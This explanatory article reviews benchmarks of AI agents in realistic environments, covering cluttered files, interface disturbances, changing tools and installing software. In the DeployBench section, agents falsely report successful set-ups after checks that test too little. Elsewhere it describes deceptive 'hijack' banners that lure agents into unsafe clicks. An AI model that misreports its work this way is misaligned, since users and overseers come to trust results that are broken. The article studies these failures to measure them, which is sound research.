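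The scoring also differs. A ShellBench task graded on a rubric passes only if the agent meets every criterion, usually seven or eight, while WorkWorlds counts each criterion separately. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of nine criteria would meet all nine only 63% of the time. Of the 90 rubrics, 77 require agents to name sources, which is easy to miss when everything else is correct. How often agents miss this requirement also depends on the scaffold. With the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts at the dinner task failed only the sources criterion in the Codex scaffold, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues rescored the results without the criteria on sources and outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place among the scaffolds to first.

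Some of the recorded failures are probably mistakes by the AI judge. People who graded a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts disagreed with it on 16 of the 80 criteria it had failed and 12 of the 198 it had passed. Because one failed criterion fails the whole task, wrongly failed criteria lower the score by more than their share of all criteria.

Searching may also have actually been easier in ShellBench, which has a quarter as many files as the larger PharmaCo seats and tested newer models than the March 2026 versions in WorkWorlds. If agents have become better at finding evidence, a larger share of their remaining failures will come after they have found it. Only rerunning the WorkWorlds comparison with current models would settle whether this has happened.

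ShellBench has no tidy version of each workspace, so it cannot be used to make the comparison. Its workspaces are also cluttered by design, since developers created the files around a scenario and reviewers then checked that the task was fair. The dinner task, for example, contains conflicting listings because someone wanted the agent to resolve them. A file system that has accumulated over years might contain fewer traps and more missing information.

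### Harder environments and harder tasks

Other benchmarks with realistic surroundings also produce low scores, but not because of realism alone. The scores reflect both the difficulty of the environment and the difficulty of the task or request. A feature belongs to the environment if a builder could remove it without changing the agent's goal or the standard of success. Otherwise, it makes the task itself or the request harder.

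*AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets 437 tasks in tool use, data analysis and online research. Agents get general tools for browsing, searching, handling files and running code, rather than tools chosen for each task. They also have access to the whole internet, where they may have to find more specialised tools. The best of the 15 models, GPT-5, averaged 46%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 37%. Both models date from 2025, so these scores are out of date.

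Comparisons within the benchmark are more useful for this question. Xi and colleagues removed one complication at a time from subsets of the tasks and measured success again.

| Complication | What it changes | GPT-5, without → with | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key information is in files, among distractors | Environment | 61.7% → 49.6% | 33.3% → 18.7% |
| The agent must discover the tools it needs | Environment | 53.6% → 46.8% | 33.3% → 26.9% |
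| The request contains false details | Request | 48.2% → 40.7% | 27.8% → 25.0% |

Hiding the information had the largest effect on both models, which fits the WorkWorlds result. But the simplified version gave the agent the information directly, which is more help than an expert's selection provides. GPT-5's 12-point loss therefore reflects the difficulty of reading and filtering the files as well as finding them. Xi and colleagues report no margins of error for these comparisons.

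False details in a request aren't a difference between environments, because the request would contain the same errors on any machine. They are still a realistic difficulty, since people misremember things. In one example, a user describes a half-forgotten anime and gets some of the plot wrong.

Data cleaning is harder to classify. Earlier benchmarks often supply data that someone has already cleaned, which is preparation of the environment, like installing a library. In AgentGym2, the agent must clean the data as instructed to get the right answer, so cleaning is part of the task. The lower scores most models get in data analysis therefore partly reflect a longer task.

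GPT-5 classified 23% of failures on average as insufficient exploration, and 35% in online research, where agents tended to end their searches too early. The agents in PharmaCo similarly stopped looking even though they had no limit on tool calls. Agents that found a relevant tool in more tasks succeeded more often, but their success was still limited because they also had to call the tool correctly and combine it with others.

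*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the largest file collections of these benchmarks, with 20,476 files across workspaces for five jobs, including logistics manager and software developer. AI agents generated folder structures suited to each job, a crawler filled them with public documents, and language models wrote related emails and meeting notes. Human annotators then wrote 388 tasks inside the finished workspaces. As in PharmaCo, the environment came before the tasks. A workspace has about 4,100 files on average, and a task needs fewer than five of them.

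On a subset of 100 tasks, the best combination of model and scaffold met nearly 60% of the scoring criteria, and the average over 27 combinations was 43.3%. Agents were weakest at connecting information across file formats and at tracing versions, such as telling a reviewed report from the final one. The environment creates the need to trace versions, since a builder could remove it by supplying only the final report. Connecting a chart to the spreadsheet behind it is usually part of the task itself, so an agent would still have to do it if the folder contained only those two files.

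Average scores fell from 51.4% on easy tasks to 35.7% on hard ones. This drop is little evidence of how environments affect scores, since tasks at all three levels use the same five workspaces. Agents generally did better in the developer's and researcher's files than in the product manager's, but the tasks there were different too, so this gap is equally hard to interpret. To separate the effect of the workspace from that of the task, Tang and colleagues would have had to run the same tasks with only the necessary files, which their annotators had already listed for every task.

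Tang and colleagues also had twenty experts work on the same 100 tasks with the same files, and let them use agents as assistants. The experts met 80.7% of the criteria, with no significant decline on the hard tasks. The workspaces evidently contained enough for much better work than the agents produced alone, and Tang and colleagues attribute the experts' better results to their ability to see how files relate to one another. It is unclear how much of the 20-point lead came from finding the right files and how much from knowing what to do with them.

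## Variation in interfaces, tools and versions

Employees with the same files and the same request may see different screens. One uses a dark theme, another has the menus in German, and a third has a pop-up covering the button they need. These differences don't change the goal or the standard of success, so they belong to the environment, not the task. Tools can differ in the same way, as when a new version of a service has a different name or returns results in a different format. Several research teams have made such changes while keeping the task fixed, to measure how much success depends on them.

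### One task in eight versions of an app

In November 2025, Ullrich and colleagues published one of the first large controlled studies of this kind. They built six simple apps (a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a code editor and a shop) whose appearance and content researchers can change by editing a settings file. They made a standard version and seven variations. Three variations changed how the apps looked (a dark theme, a black-and-white theme and a hard-to-read script font), and four changed the text (long descriptions, misleading descriptions, adversarial text and a German translation). Seven agents attempted fifteen easy tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list, in more than 10,000 runs. A run succeeded only if the final state of the apps matched the target exactly.

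Kimi-VL, a small open model, succeeded 63% of the time in one version and 4% in another, counting only tasks it completed at least once in some version. This apparently excludes about half of the fifteen tasks. Over all fifteen, its success rate ranged from 29% to 2%. The relative fall is about as large, but the model was unreliable even in the version where it did best.

| Model | Standard version | Average of the seven variations | Lowest of all eight | Highest of all eight |
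|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 81% | 78% (standard) | 84% (script font) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 76% | 69% (dark theme) | 82% (German) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 28% | 5% (dark theme) | 43% (script font) |
| Kimi-VL | 21% | 12% | 2% (German, adversarial text) | 29% (black and white) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 9% | 2% (German) | 23% (misleading text) |

If the seven variations are equally common in the field, the gap between the first two columns of figures is a rough estimate of the mean shift. A test in the standard version would then overstate the success of UI-TARS, a model trained to operate screens, by 13 percentage points and that of Kimi-VL by 9. It would slightly understate GPT-4o's success, because GPT-4o happened to do worst in that version.

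Success also varied widely between versions for the weaker models Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS, with a standard deviation across versions more than twice that within a single version. A tester could not have ranked the versions from easy to hard in advance, because German was Claude's best version and one of Kimi-VL's two worst.

Some of the largest effects came from combinations of settings. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, UI-TARS succeeded 69% of the time with the standard theme and 6% with the dark one. At 1280 × 720, the figures were 63% and 61%. Testing each setting separately could have missed the problem, because the dark theme was almost harmless at the lower resolution and the higher resolution helped slightly with the standard theme. Conflicts between software versions are hard to find for the same reason.

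GPT-4o's success depended on the accessibility tree, a simplified text description of the buttons and fields on a page, which it normally received together with a screenshot. The tree stays much the same when a font or colour changes. In a smaller test with six combinations of themes and languages, GPT-4o succeeded every time with the tree. With screenshots alone, it succeeded 11% of the time in five combinations and never in the sixth. Its success rate varied little in both cases, so low variance is not evidence of competence.

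All these models are now old, and the tasks were very short. When Ullrich and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten longer tasks that spanned several apps, its average reward was only 0.22 out of 1, even with the accessibility tree. They ran those tasks only in the standard version, so the results don't show whether an agent that performs consistently across versions when adding an item to a list would do so on work that takes fifty steps.

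### Tests with newer models

More recent models also perform worse when something disrupts the interface. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven scaffolds, six with GPT-5.5 and one with Claude Opus 4.8, on 207 web and phone tasks. They added 42 kinds of disturbance by altering saved copies of real websites and the source code of open-source Android apps. Some disturbances are visual, such as cookie banners and tiny text, while others affect timing, how controls behave or what the content on the page means. Each agent attempted each task three times in the clean version and three times in the disturbed one, and Wu and colleagues counted the task as solved in that version if any of the three attempts succeeded.

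All seven agents did worse with disturbances. On web tasks, the strongest agent, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and the weakest, WebVoyager, fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. The two phone agents each solved 14 of 35 tasks in the clean apps. In the disturbed apps, one solved nine and the other three, although both ran on GPT-5.5. Relative to their clean scores, the seven agents lost between 13.8% and 78.6%.

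Counting the best of three attempts probably makes these losses look smaller than they would be for a user. Suppose a disturbance cuts an agent's chance of success on one attempt from 0.8 to 0.5, a loss of 37.5%. The chance of at least one success in three independent attempts falls only from 0.99 to 0.88. The ten-step limit makes the losses look larger, because an agent that takes a detour may run out of steps. In one shopping task, the agent clicked a deceptive banner, returned to the search and reached the limit before it could finish. The limit still seems reasonable, because people in a pilot study completed a sample of the disturbed tasks within ten steps.

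Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, applied nine disturbances to the 369 desktop tasks of an existing benchmark, OSWorld. Their paper is recent but most of their models are not. The best of them, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 24.2% of tasks on an undisturbed desktop and 18.1% on average across the nine disturbances. (The average of 18.7% in the paper includes the undisturbed score.)

| Disturbance | Success of UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
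|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| Marks on the screen | 23.3% |
| Subtitles | 22.8% |
| Accidental click | 22.5% |
| Lost network connection | 22.0% |
| App minimised | 20.8% |
| Overlapping windows | 19.3% |
| Changed resolution | 11.7% |
| Request to log in | 10.5% |
| Pop-ups | 10.3% |

Three disturbances account for most of the loss, and the other six lowered the score by five points or less. The lost connection probably had so little effect because many desktop tasks don't need the internet. An average over the nine depends heavily on which disturbances the researchers included.

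It is hard to tell from these studies whether newer agents are steadier, because none of them tests older and newer models under the same disturbances. In Ullrich and colleagues' apps, the stronger models varied less in relative terms, which suggests that steadiness improves with general ability. But a stronger model can evidently remain fragile in a fragile scaffold. GPT-5.5, which is much stronger than GPT-4o, still lost between 14% and 43% of its clean score on the web tasks, depending on the scaffold.

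### How a changed screen leads to failure

Scaffolds differ in how the model sees the screen and how it specifies where to click. Some have the model give the coordinates of a point. Others have it choose an element from a list, and the scaffold then finds and clicks that element. The losses that Wu and colleagues measured under visual disturbances corresponded closely to which of these two methods the scaffold used.

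| Scaffold | What the model sees | How it selects a target | Loss under visual disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Tool output, no screenshots | Tool call | 6.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | Coordinates | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | Coordinates | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Screenshot, recognised text and icons | Coordinates | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Labelled screenshot, element text | Page element | 20.0% |
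| Browser-Use | Screenshot, page structure | Page element | 41.4% |
| AppAgent | Labelled screenshot, page structure | Page element | 62.5% |

The three scaffolds that rely on page elements lost the most. Wu and colleagues suggest that a description of the page helps only while it matches what is on the screen. For instance, a cookie banner may cover a button that the description still lists, so the agent tries to click a button it can't reach. This would also explain why the accessibility tree made GPT-4o so steady in the earlier study, where the changes in fonts and colours left the structure of the page intact.

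The pattern is only suggestive, because there are just seven scaffolds and they differ in many other ways. The phone figures also come from very few tasks. Losses of 62.5% and 12.5% are exactly five-eighths and one-eighth, so AppAgent probably went from eight solved tasks to three, and Mobile-Agent-E from eight to seven.

Agents that click by screen coordinates can misplace their clicks. Sun and colleagues found that UI-TARS often missed its target when the resolution changed or when marks and subtitles appeared on the screen. It also clicked needlessly on pop-ups that weren't covering anything and worked in the wrong window when several were open. An agent that reads the page's structure would avoid some of these errors, so neither method is safer against every kind of change.

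Failing agents often repeat themselves. Agents in Ullrich and colleagues' runs averaged 1.5 loops of repeated actions when they failed and 0.2 when they succeeded. UI-TARS looped nearly twice as often with the dark theme as with the standard one. The repetition is probably more a symptom of failure than a cause of it. An agent whose click misses will see an unchanged screen, and if it doesn't work out why, it will naturally click again.

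The more basic problem is that agents fail to notice when a step did not work or when something else changed the screen. Sun and colleagues describe an agent that was creating a Python file when a simulated accidental click opened the Help menu. The agent turned to the menu and did not return to the file. In another case, an outside event closed a window, and the agent attributed this to its own last action. Agents also carried on working without a network connection, or at a login screen whose password they didn't have, because they assumed the computer was working properly. That assumption is reasonable in a prepared environment, where the builders have made sure it is true.

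Wu and colleagues' results by type of disturbance fit this account. Timing disturbances, such as delays and interruptions, caused the largest loss, at 35.3%, followed by misleading content at 26.7%, unexpected behaviour of controls at 23.1% and visual changes at 16.0%. An agent may read the current screen correctly and still act on a mistaken belief about what its earlier actions achieved. The figures for single disturbances, which range from almost nothing for a greyscale blur to 100% for an incoming call, are less useful because each is based on only about five tasks.

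Disturbances also made agents take unsafe actions. Claude Computer Use avoided such actions in 98.6% of clean runs and 78.6% of disturbed ones. Wu and colleagues used several fake search bars and banners that lead to a page with the message "You are hijacked!", and counted reaching that page as unsafe. Part of the drop therefore comes from deceptive design, which is closer to an attack than to ordinary variation.

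### The same apps on different people's phones

Two people who install the same app soon have different screens, because the app fills with their own messages, orders and recommendations. This content isn't put there to disrupt an agent and, unlike a pop-up, it doesn't go away. To measure its effect, Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, took ten fictional user profiles from an existing dataset, PersonaLens, and filled ten simulated phone apps with content to suit each user's interests, without changing the apps' structure. Six open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters attempted 120 tasks on each user's phone.

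On average the models completed 50% of the tasks, but they completed only 17% to 26%, depending on the model, for all ten users. That share would be 50% if success depended only on the task, and almost zero if every attempt were an independent coin toss.

Differences between phones explain only part of the gap, because success also varies from run to run. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every phone would complete a task for all ten users only 35% of the time. The averages for individual users are even weaker evidence that the phones matter. They range from 43.8% to 53.1%, a spread of about nine points, but chance alone would produce a spread of five or six points, by a rough calculation that treats each user's 720 attempts as independent.

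Park and colleagues also divided each task into steps and compared steps on screens with personal content to steps on screens that look the same for everyone. The agents' completion rate was 12 percentage points lower on personal screens, and all six models showed a drop. Some of that gap is probably because the steps on personal screens are harder, since the other screens mostly hold ordinary navigation buttons, and pressing "Settings" is easier than finding one post among twenty.

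In two errors, the request gave the exact title and the agent still chose the wrong item. In the first, the right post was further down the list, and the agent opened one with a similar title instead of scrolling. In the second, the right video was already visible, but the agent chose a different one. Personal content evidently supplies plausible wrong answers, and an app with a few generic items would contain fewer. Agents in WorkWorlds had a related problem when they stopped searching before they reached the evidence.

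### Tools that change

Agents that call software tools directly don't have to find buttons, but they depend on each tool's name, description and output format. Companies rename tools, withdraw them and change what they return. Lv and colleagues (July 2026) studied the effects of such changes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained one copy on worked examples and another by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward for correct answers. Both learned to use invented tools for calculations and questions about places, and scored almost perfectly while the tools stayed the same. Lv and colleagues then changed the environment in ways neither copy had met in training.

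- **Requests.** They reworded the instruction, left parts of it implicit or buried it in irrelevant detail.
- **Names and formats.** They added meaningless endings to tool names, replaced names with synonyms or gave a tool a random label such as "Tool_2A3D", so that only the description showed what it did. In another test, a familiar tool kept its name but the description now forbade its use.
- **Outputs.** A tool returned a table or a raw log in place of its usual structured data, reported an error or returned nothing at all. Some messages told the agent to use a new value or another tool.
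- **Rules and order.** A tool that used to multiply a number by 0.5 now multiplied it by 0.1. Elsewhere, one new tool replaced a whole sequence, or the agent had to call two tools in the opposite order.
- **Subject.** They moved the whole problem to a new domain where the same reasoning still worked.

Both copies got worse, in different ways. The copy trained on examples tended to stick to the tool names and sequences it had memorised. The one trained by reinforcement learning relied more on what tools did, but often failed to detect that a task had become impossible. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which pushed the model towards reaching an answer. At work, an agent with the first tendency may fail after an update, while one with the second may keep going when it should report that it can't do the job.

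One of their measures captures the same repetition that appears in agents that work through a screen. An agent's exploration score is

$$e^{-(n-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of times it makes the same invalid call. Changing course after one failure gives a score of 1, a second identical call reduces it to 0.37, and a third to 0.14. The penalty suits a tool that no longer exists. It would be too harsh for a service that has timed out, where trying again is often the right response.

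These experiments are good evidence that an agent can depend on the details of its training environment, but poor evidence about how much performance current agents lose when a tool changes. The model dates from 2024, and Lv and colleagues had trained it narrowly on the tools they later altered, whereas commercial models are trained on a far wider range of tools. Zhou and colleagues tested more models, but nearly all of them were small too, so their results have a similar limitation.

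### Training on varied environments

Domain randomisation, the remedy from robotics, should help if agents fail because their training environments were too uniform. Three of the teams tried a version of it, and each reports an improvement.

Sun and colleagues trained UI-TARS by reinforcement learning on 128 tasks from their own benchmark, with disturbances included. They also added an "onlooker", a second copy of the model that summarises changes on the screen and checks the computer for faults before work begins. Average success across the nine disturbances rose from 18.1% to 22.3%. Most of this improvement came from a better agent overall, since success on the undisturbed desktop also rose, from 24.2% to 27.8%. The loss from disturbances shrank only from 6.1 points to 5.5.

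The gains were largest for pop-ups, at 11 points, and for login requests, at almost 10. The pop-up gain is convincing because the agent learned to dismiss pop-ups. The login gain would carry over less well to the field. When the onlooker finds a fault at the start, it reports the problem and requests a new set-up of the environment. A test system can provide that at once, but at work a person would have to log in.

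Park and colleagues trained one of their models, Qwen3-VL-8B, in two stages.

| Stage | Tasks completed | Tasks completed for all ten users |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.5% | 22.5% |
| After training on worked examples | 55.1% | 20.0% |
| After further training across users | 64.5% | 27.5% |

Ordinary training on examples raised average success by almost eight points but did not make the agent more consistent across users. In the second stage, the model attempted the same kind of task twice on each of two users' phones. It received credit for the steps on personal screens that succeeded in some of the four attempts and failed in others. This stage improved both success and consistency, and training with eight users instead of one raised success by about nine points. The experiment shows that the agent can adapt to the content of users it has not seen before, but it did not test the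 agent on new apps.

Lv and colleagues took the simplest approach and added altered tool names and abnormal outputs to the worked examples. They report that this reduced the losses, because the model could no longer rely on memorised patterns. However, some of their tests used the same general kinds of disturbance, and a company's systems may change in ways no developer thought to include. Developers can widen the range by generating environments automatically, but they still have to decide what should vary.

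In both experiments that include figures for the original agent, training raised average success much more clearly than it reduced the differences in success between environments. The higher average is still useful to someone who needs work done, but a rising score in a varied test does not by itself show that an agent has become less sensitive to its surroundings.

### Whether artificial disturbances resemble real ones

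The researchers chose nearly all of these disturbances themselves, so the results could understate or overstate how well agents would perform in the field.

These tests probably present disturbances more often than real use does. A pop-up or delay is present in every disturbed run but only some of the time on a real computer, so the average loss there is proportionally smaller. UI-TARS lost 13.9 points when every task came with pop-ups. If they appeared in one task out of ten, the average loss would be 1.4 points. Users can also close a pop-up or set the resolution before the agent starts. Some of Wu and colleagues' disturbances are deliberate traps, which most workplace software doesn't contain.

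In other respects the tests are too mild. The eight versions of Ullrich and colleagues' calendar differ in colours, fonts and text but have the same functions. An agent that moves between two companies may have to use two different calendar products, with different menus and different ways of inviting a colleague to a meeting. Most of the tests also introduce one change at a time and use short tasks. Real systems can differ in many ways at once, and a long task gives each difference more chances to affect the result.

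The study of personalised phones partly answers the objection, because almost every user's phone has personal content. Researchers still invented the users, but Park and colleagues also ran their six models on recordings of 83 real people using 102 apps. They divided the recordings into 60,383 segments, each covering a series of actions on one screen, and compared the models' choices with what the person had done. About 86% of the segments contained text that appeared for only one user of the app. On average, the models' success was 4.9 points lower in those segments than in the rest.

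If personal content caused the whole difference, a test with only generic screens would overstate success on these recordings by about 4 points (0.86 × 4.9). That is far less than the worst losses from artificial disturbances, but it applies to most screens, not just the occasional pop-up. The average recording has five segments, so small losses on each could add up over a task.

However, the comparison doesn't establish a cause. Segments with personal text may come from different apps, involve harder requests or contain more actions, and a segment counts as a success only if every action in it is correct. For this reason, Park and colleagues treat the difference as descriptive. The scoring can also understate an agent's ability, because it fails agents that take a different but valid route, and overstate it, because an agent that makes a mistake continues from the screen the person reached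 next and doesn't have to recover. A better estimate would need current agents to carry out the same request on many real people's phones, with several attempts on each.

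## Failures of installation and configuration

In the field, an agent may have to get software running before it can use it, which means installing libraries, compilers and drivers in versions that work together. A configuration failure occurs when a particular combination of versions, settings, dependencies or permissions prevents the agent from doing this. By contrast, software still runs after a change to an app's theme or a tool's name.

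Most coding benchmarks can't record installation and configuration failures, because every attempt starts in a container that already works. Benchmark builders sometimes have little choice about this. *E2E-SWE* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to write whole programs from a description. The researchers switched off the network so that agents couldn't download a published version of the same program. This also prevented agents from installing dependencies, so the researchers put them all in the container beforehand.

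Recent models score high on older benchmarks that provide a working container. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 96.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro an almost bare machine and asked it to set up published research software. It succeeded in 27.5% of tasks. The tasks in the two benchmarks differ, so the 53-point gap doesn't measure how much the container helps. But a high score on SWE-bench evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent can build a working environment for itself.

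### One failed build

One DeployBench task was to set up SILT, a data storage system from a 2011 paper, on a current version of Linux. An agent running on GPT-5.4 Mini installed the dependencies and started the build. The compiler stopped with errors about old calls to an encryption library, a private header file, and data types that no longer existed in TBB, a library for parallel programming.

The agent treated these as outdated names. It corrected file paths and replaced old types with new ones, which fixed the easy errors but not the ones from TBB. TBB had removed a whole set of functions that SILT relied on, so renaming wasn't enough, and SILT needed new code to translate between it and the modern equivalent. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file to do this and changed eight others, and its version passed. GPT-5.4 Mini gave up and correctly reported that the set-up was only partly complete.

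A wrong repair can also make a system worse. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren et al., 2026) describes an agent that was installing FHEMPY, a Python extension for home automation. The project fixes the exact versions of its dependencies, and the installation failed because these conflicted. After repeating nearly the same command, the agent bypassed the fixed versions and used a general installer, which brought in other versions and caused further conflicts.

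### Why unusual systems are common

A tester might hope to cover most real systems by testing a typical one. Suppose twelve features of a system matter to an installation, such as the operating system, the compiler, the graphics driver and the network settings, and each is ordinary on 97% of systems. If the features are independent, the share of systems with at least one unusual feature is

$$1 - 0.97^{12} \approx 0.31$$

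About 26% of systems have exactly one unusual feature and 5% have two or more. That 5% is spread over 4,083 possible combinations, so a tester who examines a few hundred systems will rarely see the same combination twice. Statisticians call this a long tail, meaning many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of the total.

Some failures occur only when two features are combined. For example, the dark theme caused trouble for UI-TARS on a high-resolution screen but not on a smaller one. Twelve features form 66 pairs, so if each pair is harmless on 99.5% of systems and the pairs are roughly independent, about 28% of systems contain at least one harmful pair.

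In practice the features are not independent, because an old operating system usually comes with an old compiler and old libraries. If no system had more than one unusual feature, 36% of systems would have one. If the same 3% of systems were unusual in all twelve respects, only 3% would have any. Correlation therefore concentrates the unusual features in fewer systems, which are probably harder to repair. An agent may also cope well with an unusual feature, so the 31% is not a failure rate.

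### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A company that keeps a list of past failures can estimate how much of the long tail is missing from it. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, puts the chance that the next case is of an unseen kind at roughly

$$\frac{N_1}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of cases so far and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once.

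Suppose the company has recorded 40 failed installations. A missing compiler caused 12 of them, the wrong Python version 8, a blocked download 6 and an outdated graphics driver 4. The other 10 each had a cause recorded only once. The estimate is therefore 10/40, so even with a repair ready for all 14 known causes, the company should expect about 25% of its next failures to have a new cause.

The reasoning can be checked by removing each of the 40 cases in turn and looking for its cause among the other 39. The cause appears there for 30 of the cases but not for the 10 whose cause was recorded only once, so a quarter of the time the removed case would have had a new cause.

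This estimate works only if the cases are independent draws from a population that stays the same. If one office's odd network setting causes five of the failures, it will look like a common problem even though no other office has it. If someone logs every failure twice, no cause appears exactly once and the estimate drops to zero, although the company has learned nothing new. Keeping one randomly chosen failure per site reduces this problem, but it doesn't help with new software releases, which create kinds of failure that the old records could not contain.

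The result also depends on what counts as a kind of failure. Wang and colleagues sort the DeployBench failures into five patterns, such as dependency problems and graphics set-up. Each pattern occurs more than once, so at that level the estimate is zero. But one of their tasks failed because of the wrong version of one library, an outdated copy of another and missing graphics tools, and that exact combination may never occur again. The most useful definition probably groups failures by the repair that fixes them.

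### From resolved imports to running programs

*EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin et al., 2025) was an early large test of whether agents can do this work. It included 329 projects in Python and 665 in Java or Kotlin, which run on the Java virtual machine (JVM). The agent had to write a script that set up each project. For Python, a program searched the code for imports it couldn't resolve, without running anything. The JVM projects had to compile. The best agent, which used GPT-4o, succeeded on 6.69% of the Python projects and 29.47% of the JVM ones.

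The choice of projects made these scores lower than they would have been for ordinary projects. Eliseeva and colleagues removed 62 Python and 309 JVM projects that a simple fixed script could set up. If the agent could have set up all of those too, its success rate without this filter would have been about 21% for Python and 52% for the JVM. They also removed projects with container files or more than one build system, some of which would have been harder. The figures are now mainly of historical interest.

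A pass rate doesn't show where an agent went wrong, so Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025) planted errors in projects' installation instructions (*Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*). One set of instructions, for example, listed Python 3.6 as supported when the project needed 3.8 or later. The agent had to identify each error, describe it, propose a fix and produce a working environment. Across 4,201 sets of faulty instructions, the highest pass rate came from Repo2Run, a specialised set-up agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet. It described 52.2% of the errors correctly and proposed the right fix for 47.3%, but only 22.9% of its environments worked.

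Kuang and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to turn feedback into effective corrections. But much of the last drop could arise because the instructions contained 2.25 errors on average, and one unrepaired error can be enough to make the set-up fail. With two errors and a 47.3% chance of fixing each, the chance of fixing both is 22%, close to the actual pass rate. This agent's larger weakness was diagnosis, since it misdescribed nearly half of the errors. A newer model might do much better. Kuang and colleagues deliberately used a weak model to check that the planted errors caused failures, because a stronger one might have repaired the errors without being asked.

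Definitions of a successful set-up also vary. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. A project is installable if its dependencies install, testable if its tests run, and runnable if the program itself starts or completes a full workflow. The paper's agent, also called HerAgent, made 23 of 24 C and C++ projects installable, 20 testable and 17 runnable. It would have scored 96% on a benchmark that checked only installation and 71% on one that started the programs. Even the runnable level is fairly lenient, because a single successful command is enough to reach it.

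HerAgent runs its set-up script, reads the errors and revises the script. With one attempt at each of 96 EnvBench Python projects, it set up 42. GPT-5, the model HerAgent runs on, set up 9 when it wrote scripts without feedback, even with five attempts at each. Feedback matters because an agent that writes the whole script in advance has to foresee every missing library. When the agent built the media player mpv, one of the C projects, the build stopped because a library was missing. After the agent installed it, the build stopped again for a second missing library, and then for a third.

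*EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage over general coding agents on 54 scientific and open-source projects. EnvAgent produced 43.5 working containers on average, compared with 23.5 for Codex and Claude Code with the same models. But the rival agents averaged only 23 to 84 seconds and a few hundred tokens per project, while EnvAgent averaged 12 to 43 minutes. The rivals had probably written a container file and stopped without building it, which is all the prompt literally required. The models were also deliberately old and mostly cheap, so the result is better evidence for the value of testing one's work than for any limit on what coding agents can do.

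### Research software on a bare machine

DeployBench is a harder test because the environment the agent sets up has to run an actual experiment. Its 51 tasks come from research published between 2008 and 2025 in machine learning, computer systems and scientific computing. Each agent received the paper, its code and a new virtual machine without graphics drivers, and was not allowed to use ready-made containers. It had between 10 and 60 minutes, depending on the task. A hidden program then ran a short version of one of the paper's experiments and checked the output. Wang and colleagues included only tasks they had managed to set up themselves, so the benchmark leaves out the most difficult cases.

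The five models passed between 7.8% and 51.0% of the tasks, and all five failed the same 19. Of the 181 failures, 45% produced a general error, such as a crash or a missing package, when the hidden program ran. In the other 55%, the program ran without such an error but the experiment didn't produce what it should have, so a test that checked only for error messages would have counted them as successes.

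Wang and colleagues report that the 19 unsolved tasks involved 3.5 of their five failure patterns on average, compared with 2.6 for tasks that some models solved. This comparison is biased because they counted a pattern if it appeared in any failed run, and the unsolved tasks had five failed runs each, while the others had fewer. More failed runs would turn up more patterns even if the tasks were equally complicated, so the difference alone doesn't show that combinations of problems are especially hard.

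In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped on its own before reaching a limit on time or steps. Wang and colleagues call this the dominant problem, but the agent falsely reported success in only 60 of those cases, a third of all failures. In another 32 it reported partial success. Those reports were sensible, since only 1 of the 33 runs that stopped with such a report passed.

| Model | Tasks passed, of 51 | Failures in which the agent stopped and reported success | Estimated share of success reports that were true |
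|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26 | 12 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 | 5 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 15 | 48% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6 | 11 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4 | 17 | 19% |

The last column assumes that every run that passed also reported success, and that no run that hit a limit did. On that basis, a success report from DeepSeek-V4-Pro was more likely to be true than one from GPT-5.3-Codex, although DeepSeek passed slightly fewer tasks.

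The three best models falsely reported success 32 times. Each time, the agent had run a meaningful check on the software, but the check tested the wrong thing or too little. In one task, GPT-5.3-Codex had to set up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. It installed the method's own library, tried it on a toy model and reported success. When the hidden program ran a short version of the paper's experiment, which adapts a real language model, the run stopped at once because another library was missing.

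The instructions partly explain the failures. They told agents to confirm the set-up with "a simple smoke test", such as a small demonstration, and not to run the full experiments. An agent could do exactly this and still fail. But the instructions also said that the user would run experiments on the machine later, and the report would not have helped a user who tried to run the AdaLoRA experiment.

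### Why a mistaken success is worse than an error

An error message gives the agent a reason to try something else and, if that fails, shows the user that the agent needs help. When an agent wrongly concludes that it has finished, it stops trying and the user doesn't learn that it needs help. The software worked in 26 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 51 tasks. The agent wrongly reported success in 12 and ran out of time or steps in the other 13. The user can see straight away that those 13 need attention, but has to check all 38 reported successes to find the 12 false ones, and so has to look at every task.

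Retries also help less when some failures aren't visible. If each attempt had an independent 51% chance of success and every failure were visible, a second attempt would raise the success rate to 76%. If only the 13 visible failures led to a second attempt, the rate would rise to 64%. On a long job, the agent may also build later steps on a broken installation and then look for the fault in the wrong place.

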